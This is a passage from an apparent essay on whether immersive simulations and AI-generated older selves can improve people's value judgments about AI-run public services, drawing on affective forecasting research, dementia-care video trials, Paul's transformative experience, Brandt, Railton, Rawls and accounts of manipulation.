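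Those arguments were all favorable because the researchers instructed the model to show how each path could turn out well. An older self might describe earning tenure or drinking coffee on the porch with a partner, but none had dropped out of medical school or regretted the move to New York. Someone who met both older selves heard only about good outcomes for each option, so they couldn't use the conversations to compare the risks.

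The older self also had no knowledge of the future to share. It combined the participant's hopes with a plausible life generated by a language model and presented the result as memory. This can still be useful. If someone has said she loves teaching and neither of her options involves it, a character who points this out helps her apply a value she already holds. But if she switches because the older doctor sounded contented, she has learned very little, since the system would have produced an equally contented engineer. People are also bad at predicting their own feelings, so her sense that the doctor's life would suit her isn't good evidence that it would.

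Researchers can't separate these two cases by counting switches, and a follow-up would help only partly. They could ask people a year later whether they had acted on their choice and whether they regretted it, then compare their answers with the control group's. Even then, the answer would depend on what counts as doing better. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomised trial of an AI agent that helped people reflect on their careers. A month later, its users were exploring a wider range of careers than the comparison group, but the conversations had also made them less inclined to settle on a goal. That could be good for someone who was about to commit too early but bad for someone who needed to decide.

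The saving experiments have the same gap. Hershfield and colleagues had good reasons to think that Americans save too little, but a student with high-interest debt may be right to put nothing into a pension. Seeing an aged image of her own face would still push her towards saving.

For questions about AI, a designer could introduce the respondent to an older self who has lived contentedly with AI-run offices for thirty years, or to one who lost her flat and never found out why. Either would have the respondent's own face and voice, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues think makes the older self's influence particularly hard to notice or resist. Whether that influence would be manipulation depends on how one defines manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend that systems show several futures by default, tell users that these are not predictions, and let them correct an older self that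 seems wrong. These rules are sensible, but the futures shown should include some that went badly.

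## Can a simulation show what living in a different future would be like?

When people say whether AI systems should run most public services, they are partly predicting how they would feel after living with that arrangement for years. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasts. Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, divide a forecast into four parts: whether the feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. People are good at predicting whether a feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant, and a more recent review, the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*, reports no notable errors in these predictions. They are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last.

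### How people misjudge their future feelings

The most common error is the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how much an event will affect one's feelings. Wilson, Gilbert and the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn asked first-year students to predict how happy they would be in various university houses, shortly before a random draw decided where they would live. On a scale from 1 to 7, the predictions averaged 5.96 for desirable houses and 3.43 for undesirable ones. A year later, the students' reported happiness averaged 5.45 and 5.37. They had focused on how the houses differed, such as in looks and location, and had given too little weight to their roommates, who would move with them and mattered more to their happiness.

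Focalism is a related error, in which people think about one event and forget everything else that will be going on. Two months before a football game, college fans predicted that a win would leave them happier than usual for the next three days. Their team won, and by the following day they were no happier than usual. Before making their predictions, other fans filled in an hour-by-hour diary of what they would do on the Monday after the game, including classes, meals and time with friends. They predicted a smaller and more accurate effect.

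People also neglect adaptation, the process of getting used to things. A visitor who leaves Minneapolis in December enjoys a cloudy day at 70°F in Honolulu, but is disappointed by the same weather after a week of sunshine at 80°F. Wilson and Gilbert think a changed standard of comparison only partly explains this. In their view, people also explain surprising events to themselves until the events seem ordinary, and they don't anticipate this because they mostly do it without noticing.

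Finally, people project their present state onto the future. Hungry shoppers buy too much food for the coming week. In one experiment, people predicted how much they would enjoy spaghetti with meat sauce the next morning, and hungry people predicted more enjoyment than people who had eaten.

Critics dispute how large some of these errors are. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues argue that part of the apparent error in predicted intensity comes from how researchers ask the questions. A fan who predicts her happiness after a win may have the win in mind, but researchers later ask about her happiness in general. Wilson and Gilbert had already considered this objection in 2003, pointing to experiments in which people overestimated their feelings only ten minutes ahead, when they were presumably still thinking about the event. In *The impact bias is alive and well*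 (2013), they accuse Levine and colleagues of omitting contrary studies and miscoding others. But the dispute is mainly about how strong feelings are at first. Levine and colleagues accept that people may overestimate how long feelings last, and duration matters more for a question about living in a different society.

### Which errors can a headset correct?

A simulation seems most likely to help when people imagine the wrong event. Wilson and Gilbert describe a study in which women predicted how they would react to sexually harassing questions in a job interview. Most expected to feel angry, and 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one of the three questions. When an interviewer asked other women these questions, their main reaction was fear, and all of them answered every question. A respondent might similarly expect to argue with an AI housing clerk, then find in a simulation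 that she gives in almost at once.

A simulation could also put people into a state that they have trouble imagining. In one study, museum visitors were offered either a candy bar or the answers to a trivia quiz as a reward. Of those who chose before taking the quiz, 79% wanted the candy bar, compared with 40% of those who chose afterwards, when they had become curious. A third group predicted before the quiz what they would want after it, and 62% expected to want the candy bar, so they underestimated the change. Similarly, someone who has never had a machine refuse her a flat may not know how much she would want an explanation. But if she rates AI-run services while she is still angry from the simulation, she may overestimate how angry she would be over the years, when she would mostly not think about them.

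*A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* (Loisel-Fleuriot, Fovet and colleagues, 2023) compared how people expected to feel with how they felt in VR. Thirty people read and heard short descriptions of scenes, such as a beach with turquoise water, and predicted how they would feel there. They then watched a 20-second, 360-degree video of each scene in a headset. They found the pleasant scenes less pleasant, and the unpleasant scenes less unpleasant, than they had predicted. The researchers treat this as a forecasting error, but participants had predicted how they would feel in the real places, and the videos may have evoked weaker feelings than the places would. If so, a simulation could lead respondents to underestimate how strongly they would feel in the real situation.

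Focalism is a bigger problem. A twenty-minute simulated visit to an AI-run housing office makes the respondent think about that office for twenty minutes, although she might deal with it only twice a year. The simulation probably won't show her the dinner with friends that evening, because a designer has little reason to include it. She also meets everything for the first time, so a short simulation can't show her what a change is like once she has stopped noticing it. Simulation may therefore worsen both focalism and the neglect of adaptation. None of these experiments tested that prediction, but an experimenter could easily do so by having half the respondents fill in the football fans' diary before they gave their ratings.

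### Asking someone who has been there

Another way to predict a feeling is to ask someone who has just had the experience, which Gilbert calls surrogation. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) had women predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to Time, some saw the man's photograph and a profile with details such as his height and favourite film, while others saw only another woman's rating of a date with him, from 1 to 100. The women who saw only the rating predicted more accurately. A second experiment, about how students would react to a peer's evaluation of them, gave the same result. Most people still thought information about the event itself would be the better guide.

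According to a grant report for the National Science Foundation, people in Korea also made too little use of others' reports. People thought reports from friends were better than those from strangers, but the two were equally useful.

The two experiments involved only 25 and 88 predictions, all about brief events, and the reports came from fellow students. People probably differ more in their reactions to an AI-run state than to a speed date. The reports also have to be recent because, as Gilbert says in *Pleasure by Proxy* (Lambert, 2010), people are poor at remembering how happy they were but can say how happy they are now.

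Real reports are especially useful for value elicitation because they can reflect adaptation. Someone who has used an automated benefits office for five years can say how much she still minds it. The AI-generated older selves in the career experiment could not provide this evidence because they had no lived experience.

### Getting used to illness

Illness provides the clearest evidence that people fail to foresee how much they will adapt. *Surprisingness and Occupational Engagement Influence Affective Forecasting in Career-Relevant Contexts* cites converging evidence that healthy people overestimate the emotional harm of conditions such as HIV, compared with patients.

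The gap matters because health economists use such ratings to compare treatments. Suppose the public rates life with some condition at 0.5, where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is full health, while patients rate it at 0.7. Curing someone ten years before they die would then gain the equivalent of (1 − 0.5) × 10 = 5 years of full health by the public's rating, but 3 by the patients' rating.

Simulating the condition might not bring the public's ratings of it closer to patients' ratings. Someone who puts on a blindfold learns what the first twenty minutes of blindness are like, when she bumps into furniture, but not what it is like after ten years, when she can find her way around her kitchen. This may be one reason why people's attitudes towards patients got worse after the 15-minute simulation of schizophrenia that Herrera and colleagues cite.

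Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe simpler exercises that worked better. In research by the physician Peter Ubel and colleagues, drawing people's attention to how they adapt to change reduced the error in their forecasts about health. A simulation of AI-run services could similarly ask respondents how they came to feel about an earlier change, such as the closure of their local bank branch.

Patients' ratings aren't necessarily right, though. A patient may be content because she has found new pleasures, or because she has given up hoping for things she used to care about. Citizens who have lived for thirty years without a human appeals officer might be content for either reason.

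### A two-minute film about dementia

Doctors already use films to ask people about a future they have not lived through. In *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia* (2009), Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues randomly assigned 200 patients aged 65 or over at clinics in Boston to one of two groups. Both groups heard a description of advanced dementia, in which people can no longer walk, feed themselves or communicate understandably. One group then watched a two-minute film of a woman with the condition. She doesn't respond when her family tries to talk to her, and she is pushed in a wheelchair and fed puréed food.

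The participants then said whether they would want life-prolonging, limited or comfort care in that state. Life-prolonging care included resuscitation and intensive care. Limited care included hospital admission and antibiotics but not resuscitation. Comfort care aimed only to relieve symptoms.

| | Description only | Description and film |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 64% | 86% |
| Limited care | 19% | 9% |
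| Life-prolonging care | 14% | 4% |
| Uncertain | 3% | 1% |
| Changed their answer within six weeks | 29% | 6% |

The last row covers the 178 people the researchers reached again by telephone. Some of this difference was to be expected, since there is less room for change when 86% of a group gives the same answer. But consistency was also much higher with the film after correcting for chance agreement (0.79 against 0.35, where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is no better than chance).

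Volandes and colleagues think the greater stability suggests a more accurate reflection of people's values. It is good evidence that the film's effect lasted, but a misleading film could also leave a lasting impression. People who had seen the film also answered more factual questions correctly (4.5 out of 5, against 3.8), so they were probably better informed. However, the film repeated the spoken description as its narration, so this group heard the facts twice, and the trial can't show how much the pictures added. The interviewers also knew who had seen the film, and Volandes made all the follow-up calls.

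The most common criticism concerns the choice of footage. According to the paper, the team filmed without prompts or stage directions. Yet on a podcast co-hosted by Eric Widera, Volandes says that the woman wore pearls and that he did her make-up. Her three daughters cared for her, which Volandes admits is unusual. An Alzheimer's centre had supplied footage of a half-naked patient lying in her own faeces, which he thinks is probably closer to reality. The team chose the nicest version to see whether even that would have an effect.

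This is a good answer to anyone who suspects Volandes of frightening people into refusing treatment. Volandes also calls video "a biased medium", and both sides of the conversation point out that doctors' words can be at least as biased, as when they warn that resuscitation will crack a patient's ribs. But a sympathetic film can still be one-sided, and this one was organised around three things the woman could no longer do. It couldn't show whether she enjoyed her food or her daughters' company, and viewers had to judge her life from outside, just as healthy people do when they rate an illness. If people with advanced dementia adapt to it in some way, the film would not have shown it, and we can't find out by asking them.

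### Later trials and a version in VR

Later trials have mostly moved people in the same direction. *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions*, a meta-analysis, includes one with 246 hospital patients who had advanced heart failure. Of those who saw a six-minute film and received a checklist, 68% preferred to forgo resuscitation, compared with 35% of those who only heard a description. *Shared decision-making interventions in neuro-oncology practice* describes a trial with 50 brain tumour patients, in which 91% of those who watched a film chose comfort care, compared with 22% of those who didn't. An effect that large could mean most patients had badly misunderstood their options, or that the film strongly steered them towards comfort care.

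It is less clear whether the films change the care people receive. *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care*, a systematic review, covers a trial in 360 American nursing homes, 119 of which offered residents or their families a set of films. Among long-stay residents with advanced illness, 9.3% in the homes with films acquired a new order not to send them to hospital, compared with 4.2% in the other homes. But about 28% to 29% went to hospital in both groups. Staff had to find time to show the films, so many residents may never have seen one. In a later trial with more than 10,000 older hospital patients, doctors and nurses documented conversations about the goals of care for 62% of patients when specially trained educators used films, and for 50% under usual care. That trial can't separate the effect of the films from the effect of the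 educators.

In Hsieh (2020), *Virtual reality video promotes effectiveness in advance care planning*, 160 participants in Taiwan read a handout about their legal right to refuse treatment, and 120 of them also watched a six-minute film in a VR headset from the viewpoint of a patient with chronic lung disease. After the film, more of the 120 refused each of five treatments, including resuscitation and antibiotics, and fewer were uncertain. The answers of the 40 who only read the handout didn't change significantly, but a real change would often not reach significance in a group that small. Hsieh tested for changes within each group but didn't compare the groups, and says the study can't show that VR is better than ordinary video.

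The plot of the VR film is a bigger concern because nobody in it recovers. The patient goes from resuscitation in intensive care to a hospice ward, then home, and at the end the viewer sees his or her soul. Hsieh acknowledges that showing only one outcome strongly biases people's decisions, but says the hospital's consultations make up for this because they cover the pros and cons of each option. That may be true in a hospital, but a survey that recorded people's answers straight after the film would lack that safeguard.

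### Paul's vampires

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that we cannot forecast some futures at all. In her talk *The Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014), she imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. You would be immortal and very strong, but you would live on blood. All your friends and relatives have already done it, and they say it is the best thing ever. The version in her *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) adds that you have toured castles in Romania and talked to Dracula's minions, who think the choice is easy.

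Villiger's (2024) review of the debate, *Transformative Experience*, separates two parts of L. A. Paul's argument. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it changes your point of view, including what you care about. Becoming a vampire would both teach you what being a vampire is like and change your point of view.

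The usual theory of rational choice tells people to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The first kind of change is a problem for this theory because someone who can't know what an outcome would be like for her can't assign it a value that depends on what it would be like. The second kind would be a problem even if she could. A human who hates the thought of drinking blood might love it as a vampire, and it isn't clear whether the human's preferences or the vampire's should decide.

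Paul thinks this happens in ordinary life. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she argues that it is not rational to choose to have a child, or to remain childless, because of what you think having a child would be like.

*Expecting the Unexpected* replies that people often know enough about a new experience to estimate its value, because it usually resembles some familiar ones, which give them partial knowledge of what it is like. A woman who has looked after her nephew for a month might think parenthood has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 30% chance of being worth −5. Its expected value is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. She can calculate this without knowing exactly what parenthood would be like, just as an investor can value a share without knowing next year's price. This approach seems right for many experiences, but it works less well the less a new experience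 resembles familiar ones.

Other people's testimony can also help, as the speed dates showed. It answers the first part of the argument well, but the second part less well. The vampires' reports show that you would probably be glad to have become a vampire, but not that you have reason now to become someone who would be glad.

Some philosophers also object that people can decide based on their commitments and what they owe to others, rather than on what an experience would be like, particularly when a choice affects other people. This matters for AI-run services because a respondent who worries about the clerks' jobs doesn't need to know what it would feel like to live without clerks.

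### Does simulation escape the argument?

A simulation can partly avoid the first problem because it is itself an experience. If the respondent doesn't know what it is like to plead with a machine, a good simulation can teach her some of that, probably more than a description would. Simulation works less well when the experience depends on time or on being unable to leave. Someone who spends a weekend with a robotic baby learns about broken sleep, but she doesn't love the baby and can hand it back on Monday.

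The second, harder problem is that twenty minutes in a headset is unlikely to change what the respondent cares about in the way that thirty years in an AI-run society might. She would therefore judge that society by her present values. A designer could try to make the simulation long and absorbing enough to give her the outlook of someone who lives there, but if that worked, the simulation would have changed the values the survey was meant to record.

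The change might also come gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love, which can transform people little by little, even though no single step is transformative, such as smiling at a new acquaintance or having coffee and later dinner with them. A country could hand over its public services in the same way, starting with passport renewals and ending with housing appeals, while its citizens got used to each step before the next. A simulation that jumped straight to the end would show the respondent a future she might otherwise have reached gradually without objecting. Her alarm could be a useful warning, or it could arise because she hasn't had time to get used to the change.

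## When does a changed judgment count as a corrected one?

A simulation can change someone's answer by teaching her something, by upsetting her, or by giving her new values. To say that the new answer is better, a researcher needs a standard that doesn't automatically favour the latest answer. Philosophers have proposed several such standards, mostly while trying to explain what is good for a person or what justifies a moral judgment. Many standards appeal to informed preferences, meaning what someone would want if she fully and vividly understood the relevant facts.

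Suppose a man who eats pork most days rates his agreement with the statement "Factory farming is acceptable" as 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. He then spends fifteen minutes in a headset as a pregnant sow in a crate too narrow to turn around in. Afterwards he rates his agreement as 2. Whether he has corrected a mistake depends on the standard we apply.

### Brandt and repeated exposure to facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt comes close to recommending simulation. He calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings to mind all the relevant available information, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Someone who was bitten by a dog as a child may fear all dogs. If her fear would fade once she had pictured often enough how rarely dogs bite, it is irrational by Brandt's test.

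Brandt wanted only information to change a person's judgment. He ruled out evaluative language, rewards and punishments, artificially induced moods and the influence of someone's prestige. A farm simulation that played mournful music or had a narrator call the farm cruel would therefore break his rules.

Brandt's test applies to desires, so in the farming case it concerns the man's new wish that such farms would close. The wish might pass the test, because he had probably never pictured a crate before, and its width is a relevant fact. But he has seen the crate only once, and he has seen only some of the relevant facts. He would also have to picture, just as vividly, a family that can afford meat because it is cheap and a farmer who would go out of business.

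Repetition might also dull his reaction. People who work on pig farms see crates every day, and some presumably stop noticing them. If the man's distress was gone by the tenth session, Brandt's test would count it as irrational, even if he had just become numb. Vivid facts can also create aversions that nobody would call rational. In an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, someone who vividly pictured what was going on inside her friends' bodies might be unable to enjoy dinner with them.

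In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, the philosopher Adrian Piper argues that Brandt confuses conditioning, which works by association, with deliberation. She also argues that his test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational from irrational ones. If the headset merely taught the man to associate pork with feeling trapped, he would stop wanting pork without having any better reason to avoid it than before. The test can establish only that a desire that survives exposure to the facts probably doesn't depend on ignorance of them.

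### The same facts in a different form

The philosopher David Velleman raises another problem in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). People can vividly represent the same facts in different ways, and the choice can affect what they want. The man could learn how wide the crate is from a diagram, from inside it, or from the walkway where a farmer checks hundreds of sows. Each might well leave him with different feelings, and Brandt's instruction to be as vivid as possible doesn't determine which to use.

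"Vivid" is also ambiguous. In *Two Kinds of Imaginative Vividness*, Langkau distinguishes vivid mental images from vivid imaginative experiences. The man could picture the crate sharply and feel little, or become absorbed in a story about the sow while picturing almost nothing.

A defender of Brandt could reply that the man should take in the facts in all these forms. If he marks 2 whether he has seen the diagram, the walkway or the inside of the crate, his answer doesn't depend on the designer's choice among them. But this reply works only when the answers agree, because Brandt's test gives no way to choose between answers that differ.

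As with other kinds of embodiment, the view from inside the crate shows the man how he would feel there, which may not be how the sow feels. His fifteen minutes could overstate her suffering, because he knows what a slaughterhouse is and she presumably doesn't. They could also understate it, because he doesn't feel her strong urge to build a nest before she gives birth.

### Railton's informed adviser

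Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), asks what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie and his situation and makes no mistakes about how to achieve his ends. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie. The state of Lonnie's body and circumstances makes this true, and Lonnie-Plus only recognises it.

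Railton asks what a fully informed version of a person would advise that person to do, not what that version would want for itself, because the two have different needs. An article on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. A fully informed version of her would already know, so she would not want to look it up.

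People can also learn what their interests are without an adviser. In Railton's story, Lonnie happens to buy some 7-Up and feels better, and after several trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. He learns this from how his body responds. In a simulation, the designer decides what follows from each choice, so people can learn this way only if the designer has got the consequences right.

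Railton warns in a footnote that giving someone the information and abilities he needs may disturb his psychology and alter the interests one is trying to measure. He points out that even asking people about their preferences tends to affect the answers. He says this shows the need for a "perturbation theory", an account of how the measurement disturbs what it measures, but he doesn't think it justifies scepticism about people's interests.

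Factory farming affects more than the man's own good, so a different part of Railton's theory applies. Railton counts an act or policy as morally right to the extent that approving of it would be rational for someone who had full, vivid information and counted everyone's interests equally. If pigs' interests count, the man's first answer probably gave them too little weight, and the simulation may have moved him in the right direction. But he met only one sow, and Railton's standard also covers the farm workers and the people who eat the meat. How strongly he now feels doesn't show whether 2 is the answer a fully informed adviser would give.

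In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) objects that Railton doesn't say how the adviser should turn knowledge into advice. An adviser who wants leisure for himself but hard work for his actual self might enjoy seeing that self suffer. Railton could require the adviser to be benevolent, but being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is what Railton set out to define.

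Shemmer suggests that the adviser should be able, in principle, to justify the advice to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. His example is an informed self who has a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The convert would like his actual self to follow him, but the actual self has no good reason to. The man does well by this test if he can say, "I didn't know they couldn't turn around." But if he can say only that you have to feel it for yourself, his earlier self may reasonably suspect a conversion.

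### Can one person compare many lives?

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable, and the philosopher Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion a year later. A fully informed adviser would have to know what every life open to a person would be like from the inside, but some experiences rule out others. In Sobel's example, someone who has had many kisses can no longer find out what a kiss would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone.

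In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) explains why comparing lives is harder than comparing flavours of ice cream. Someone's tastes will be the same whether she eats licorice or peach, but a life of sympathetic attention to others would make her a different person from a life of "resolute obtuseness", and she may need to be the right sort of person to appreciate either. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might lack the stable personality needed to prefer one.

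Sobel considers an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. He objects that suddenly remembering a life could be very different from living it, and that the process might drive the adviser insane. The adviser might also find ordinary life so poor by comparison that he would think his actual self better off dead.

The sow is an extreme case. To know her life fully, the adviser would have to live it without language or any human understanding of farms, and then compare that life with the man's. This resembles L. A. Paul's problem of choosing whether to become a vampire, except that the adviser would also have to become human again.

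Rosati has a second objection, which would apply even if such an adviser could exist. She thinks something can be good for a person only if it connects with what that person cares about. In Norlin's illustration, an adviser needs empathy to understand how much a blunt woman hurts her friends by pointing out their faults. If the woman has no empathy, she may not care what her empathetic adviser wants. The man could say the same about a version of himself who had felt the sow's misery. Rosati isn't sure how much this proves and, as Shemmer notes, she accepts that a person can give her informed self authority if that self addresses the concerns that made her want more information.

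### Settling for less than full information

One reply to Sobel comes from crazy88's article on coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an advanced AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. As crazy88 points out, Railton's theory has to define what is good for a person in every case, but an AI would only need a good enough estimate. It could simulate several versions of a person that had developed in different ways and let them vote and bargain, so no single adviser would have to live every life. However, crazy88 admits that none of these versions could compare their own life with all the others, so some might misjudge it.

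A simpler reply is to require less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. Rosati might accept a theory that required only that the person know everything she is capable of knowing. Rosati describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person knows the available information and is free of emotional distress. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel says that Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that she imagine her options accurately.

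Sobel's later article also explains why informed desires should count for more than uninformed ones. The philosopher David Enoch had argued that it makes sense to charge a watch's battery only because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If desires determine what is good for someone, there seems to be no correct answer that better information could help them find. Sobel replies that there is still a fact about what each option would be like. A woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, but would be unhappy with him, wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would get.

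He compares this to finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. Testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, vary the order, and keep themselves from knowing which flavour is which. These steps give her a more accurate impression of each flavour without the testers deciding in advance which should win. This is the best argument for simulation that these theories offer, but it works better for a choice about one's own life than for factory farming, where the man isn't choosing how he himself would live.

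In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith doubts that informed preferences have any special authority. He accepts that people can be mistaken about how to achieve what they already value. Beyond that, he thinks people can choose how much weight to give the attitudes of various hypothetical selves, and that "you must actively create yourself".

If the man already cared about animals and believed that sows could walk around, he has corrected a mistake. If he knew about the crates and didn't care, but now does, it is less clear that his later self is the expert. The same distinction applies to the respondent whose mark for AI-run services fell from 5 to 3. She may have learned that a machine would handle her appeal, or she may have known that already and come to object to it more.

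### Rawls and considered judgments

John Rawls proposed a standard that depends less on an imaginary adviser. He starts from considered judgments, which are made under conditions that favour good judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person making one should be reasonably well informed, should not be scared or upset, and should have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also sets aside judgments made with little confidence. *Reflective Equilibrium*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, adds judgments that change over time to those set aside.

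The person then looks for general principles that fit her considered judgments. Where the two conflict, she revises one or the other until they agree, a state Rawls calls reflective equilibrium. In the wide version, which Rawls prefers, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for and against them.

The man's answer of 2, given straight after the simulation, doesn't count as a considered judgment because he was upset. But his 6 may not count either, since he knew little about crates and benefits from cheap pork. He would have to wait until he was calm and then compare both answers with his other beliefs. Perhaps he thinks it is wrong to make a dog suffer badly for a minor pleasure. If he can't find a difference between dogs and pigs that justifies treating them differently, 2 fits his beliefs better than 6. He could have worked this out without the simulation, which may only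 have prompted him to think about it.

Some philosophers think Rawls excludes too many judgments. The Stanford entry describes someone on the far right who feels a faint, uncertain attraction to equality. If he had to discard every hesitant judgment, he would lose the ones most likely to improve his views. Schmidt and a co-author argue that people can reach reasonable conclusions through reflective equilibrium without strongly filtering their judgments at the start. On their view, the man could consider his attraction to equality immediately, as long as he was willing to give it up later. This approach suits simulations better than Rawls's, because one of their main uses may be to raise doubts that people then think through.

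Reflection can also lead to a complete change of view. Michael DePaul defends a "radical" form of reflective equilibrium that allows for moral conversion. He argues that experiences such as reading novels can improve or corrupt a person's moral judgment. The usual objection to Rawls's method is that someone could bring cruel principles and cruel judgments into perfect agreement. If the man cared nothing for any animal, reflection might bring him back to 6.

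### Is emotion evidence?

Rawls excludes judgments people make while upset, but being upset may be the right response to a sow in a crate. Philosophers disagree about whether such feelings are evidence.

Peter Singer argues in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) that evolution explains some strong moral feelings without justifying them. For most of human history, people could harm one another only at close range. That may be why we recoil from pushing a man off a footbridge but not from pulling a lever that kills him just as surely. Singer sees no moral significance in how our ancestors were able to kill, so he thinks we should discount that reaction.

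Joshua Greene, whose dual-process account predicted that emotion would make people refuse to push, takes a similar view. He compares emotional reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in the conditions they were designed for and badly in new ones. By this reasoning, people should be especially wary of their first reactions to AI-run public services, since neither evolution nor experience has prepared them for these.

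The philosopher Selim Berker objects that this argument depends on the claim that physical closeness doesn't matter morally. That claim is itself a moral intuition, and no fact about evolution or the brain can establish it.

Sentimentalists such as David Hume and Adam Smith gave feeling a central place in moral judgment. Frazer, in *John Rawls*, says they looked for principles that people could endorse with all their faculties, including emotion and imagination. He also finds their influence in Rawls.

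Martha Nussbaum goes further in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), arguing that emotions are themselves judgments about what matters. In her account, compassion includes the thoughts that someone's suffering is serious, that they don't deserve it, and that their welfare is important to one's own goals. Someone who feels nothing for the sow may therefore have failed to see how bad her situation is. But emotions can be mistaken. If the man pities the sow because he thinks she dreads the slaughterhouse, and she doesn't, his pity is partly misplaced.

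Nussbaum doesn't trust every feeling either. In *Poetic Justice* (1995), she borrows Smith's idea of a judicious spectator, who cares about the people involved but has no personal stake. By that test, the man might judge better if he watched the sow than if he took her place, because inside the crate he may mostly feel sorry for himself.

More people push the man off the footbridge in VR than approve of pushing him when they read the scenario. This result can't settle which side is right, because each side could explain either it or the opposite result. Singer could call it a correction, since people overcame an arbitrary reluctance and saved more lives. A sentimentalist could say that the reluctance is how people perceive the wrongness of killing someone, and that a joystick and a computer-generated body dulled it. If fewer people had pushed in VR, the sentimentalist could have said that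 the headset improved their judgment by making the man seem real, while Singer could have said that it strengthened the arbitrary reluctance.

In the farming case, the two sides might agree with the man's new answer but disagree about what the simulation contributed. In the preface to *Animal Liberation* (1975), one of the best-known attacks on factory farming, Singer says he doesn't appeal to readers' emotions where reason can't support them. He argues that equal suffering deserves equal concern, whatever the species. Singer could welcome the simulation if it made the man take that argument seriously. But if the man changed his answer because the piglets looked sweet, he might still ignore chickens. Nussbaum could say that the man's horror helped him recognise something he had not seen from the argument alone.

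A reasonable compromise is to treat a strong feeling as a reason to look for its cause. The man was responding to something real and important if he was horrified because the sow couldn't turn around, but he learned nothing about farming if the music horrified him.

### What a simulation would have to do

| Standard | What it requires of a simulation |
|---|---|
| Brandt | Several sessions, with equally vivid scenes for each side and nothing added to set a mood |
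| Brandt, after Velleman's objection | The same facts in several forms, to see whether the answer depends on the form |
| Railton | Accurate consequences for everyone affected, and an estimate of how the simulation itself changes people |
| Limited information | Correction of the false beliefs that matter to the answer |
| Rawls | Time to calm down, then a chance to compare the new judgment with principles and opposing arguments |
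| Singer and Greene | The numbers affected, and reasons that hold up without the feeling |
| Nussbaum and the sentimentalists | Scenes that move people through features the real situation has |

No simulation could fully meet Railton's standard, and some of the other demands can conflict. For example, the repeated exposure that Brandt wants could weaken the feelings that Nussbaum thinks people need in order to judge well.

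A more modest combination is feasible. The respondent who moved from 5 to 3 could return a month later, when she is calm, and explain her answer to someone she trusts who would still mark 5. She might say that the office refused her the flat without giving a reason, and that nobody she could appeal to knew the reason either. If that would be true of the real system, and she didn't know it when she marked 5, there is good reason to count her 3 as a correction.

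## When does an immersive scenario manipulate?

A designer could move the respondent from 5 to 3 without teaching her anything true about AI-run services. Playing ominous music whenever the housing clerk speaks might be enough, or adding an invented rule that nobody can appeal. Many people would call either one manipulation. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and from rational persuasion, which offers reasons. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a long dispute over how to define it. The definition matters here because the same simulation can count as manipulation under one leading definition and not under another.

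### Three accounts of manipulation

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The definition fits subliminal messages and gaslighting, and it explains why manipulation seems to threaten people's control over their choices, since nobody can examine an influence they haven't noticed. But it is a poor fit for nagging, which people commonly count as manipulation. A teenager who asks for a new phone every day for a month hides neither the pressure nor its purpose.

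The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. On his account, manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short of these ideals. This fits Iago, who leaves Othello with false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions. Emotional blackmail is a counterexample. If a friend threatens to sulk unless you cancel a trip, you may be right that he will sulk and right to worry about it, so you haven't fallen short of any of these ideals. In a 2025 book, Noggle replies that people who give in to such pressure make a different mistake by acting against their own better judgment.

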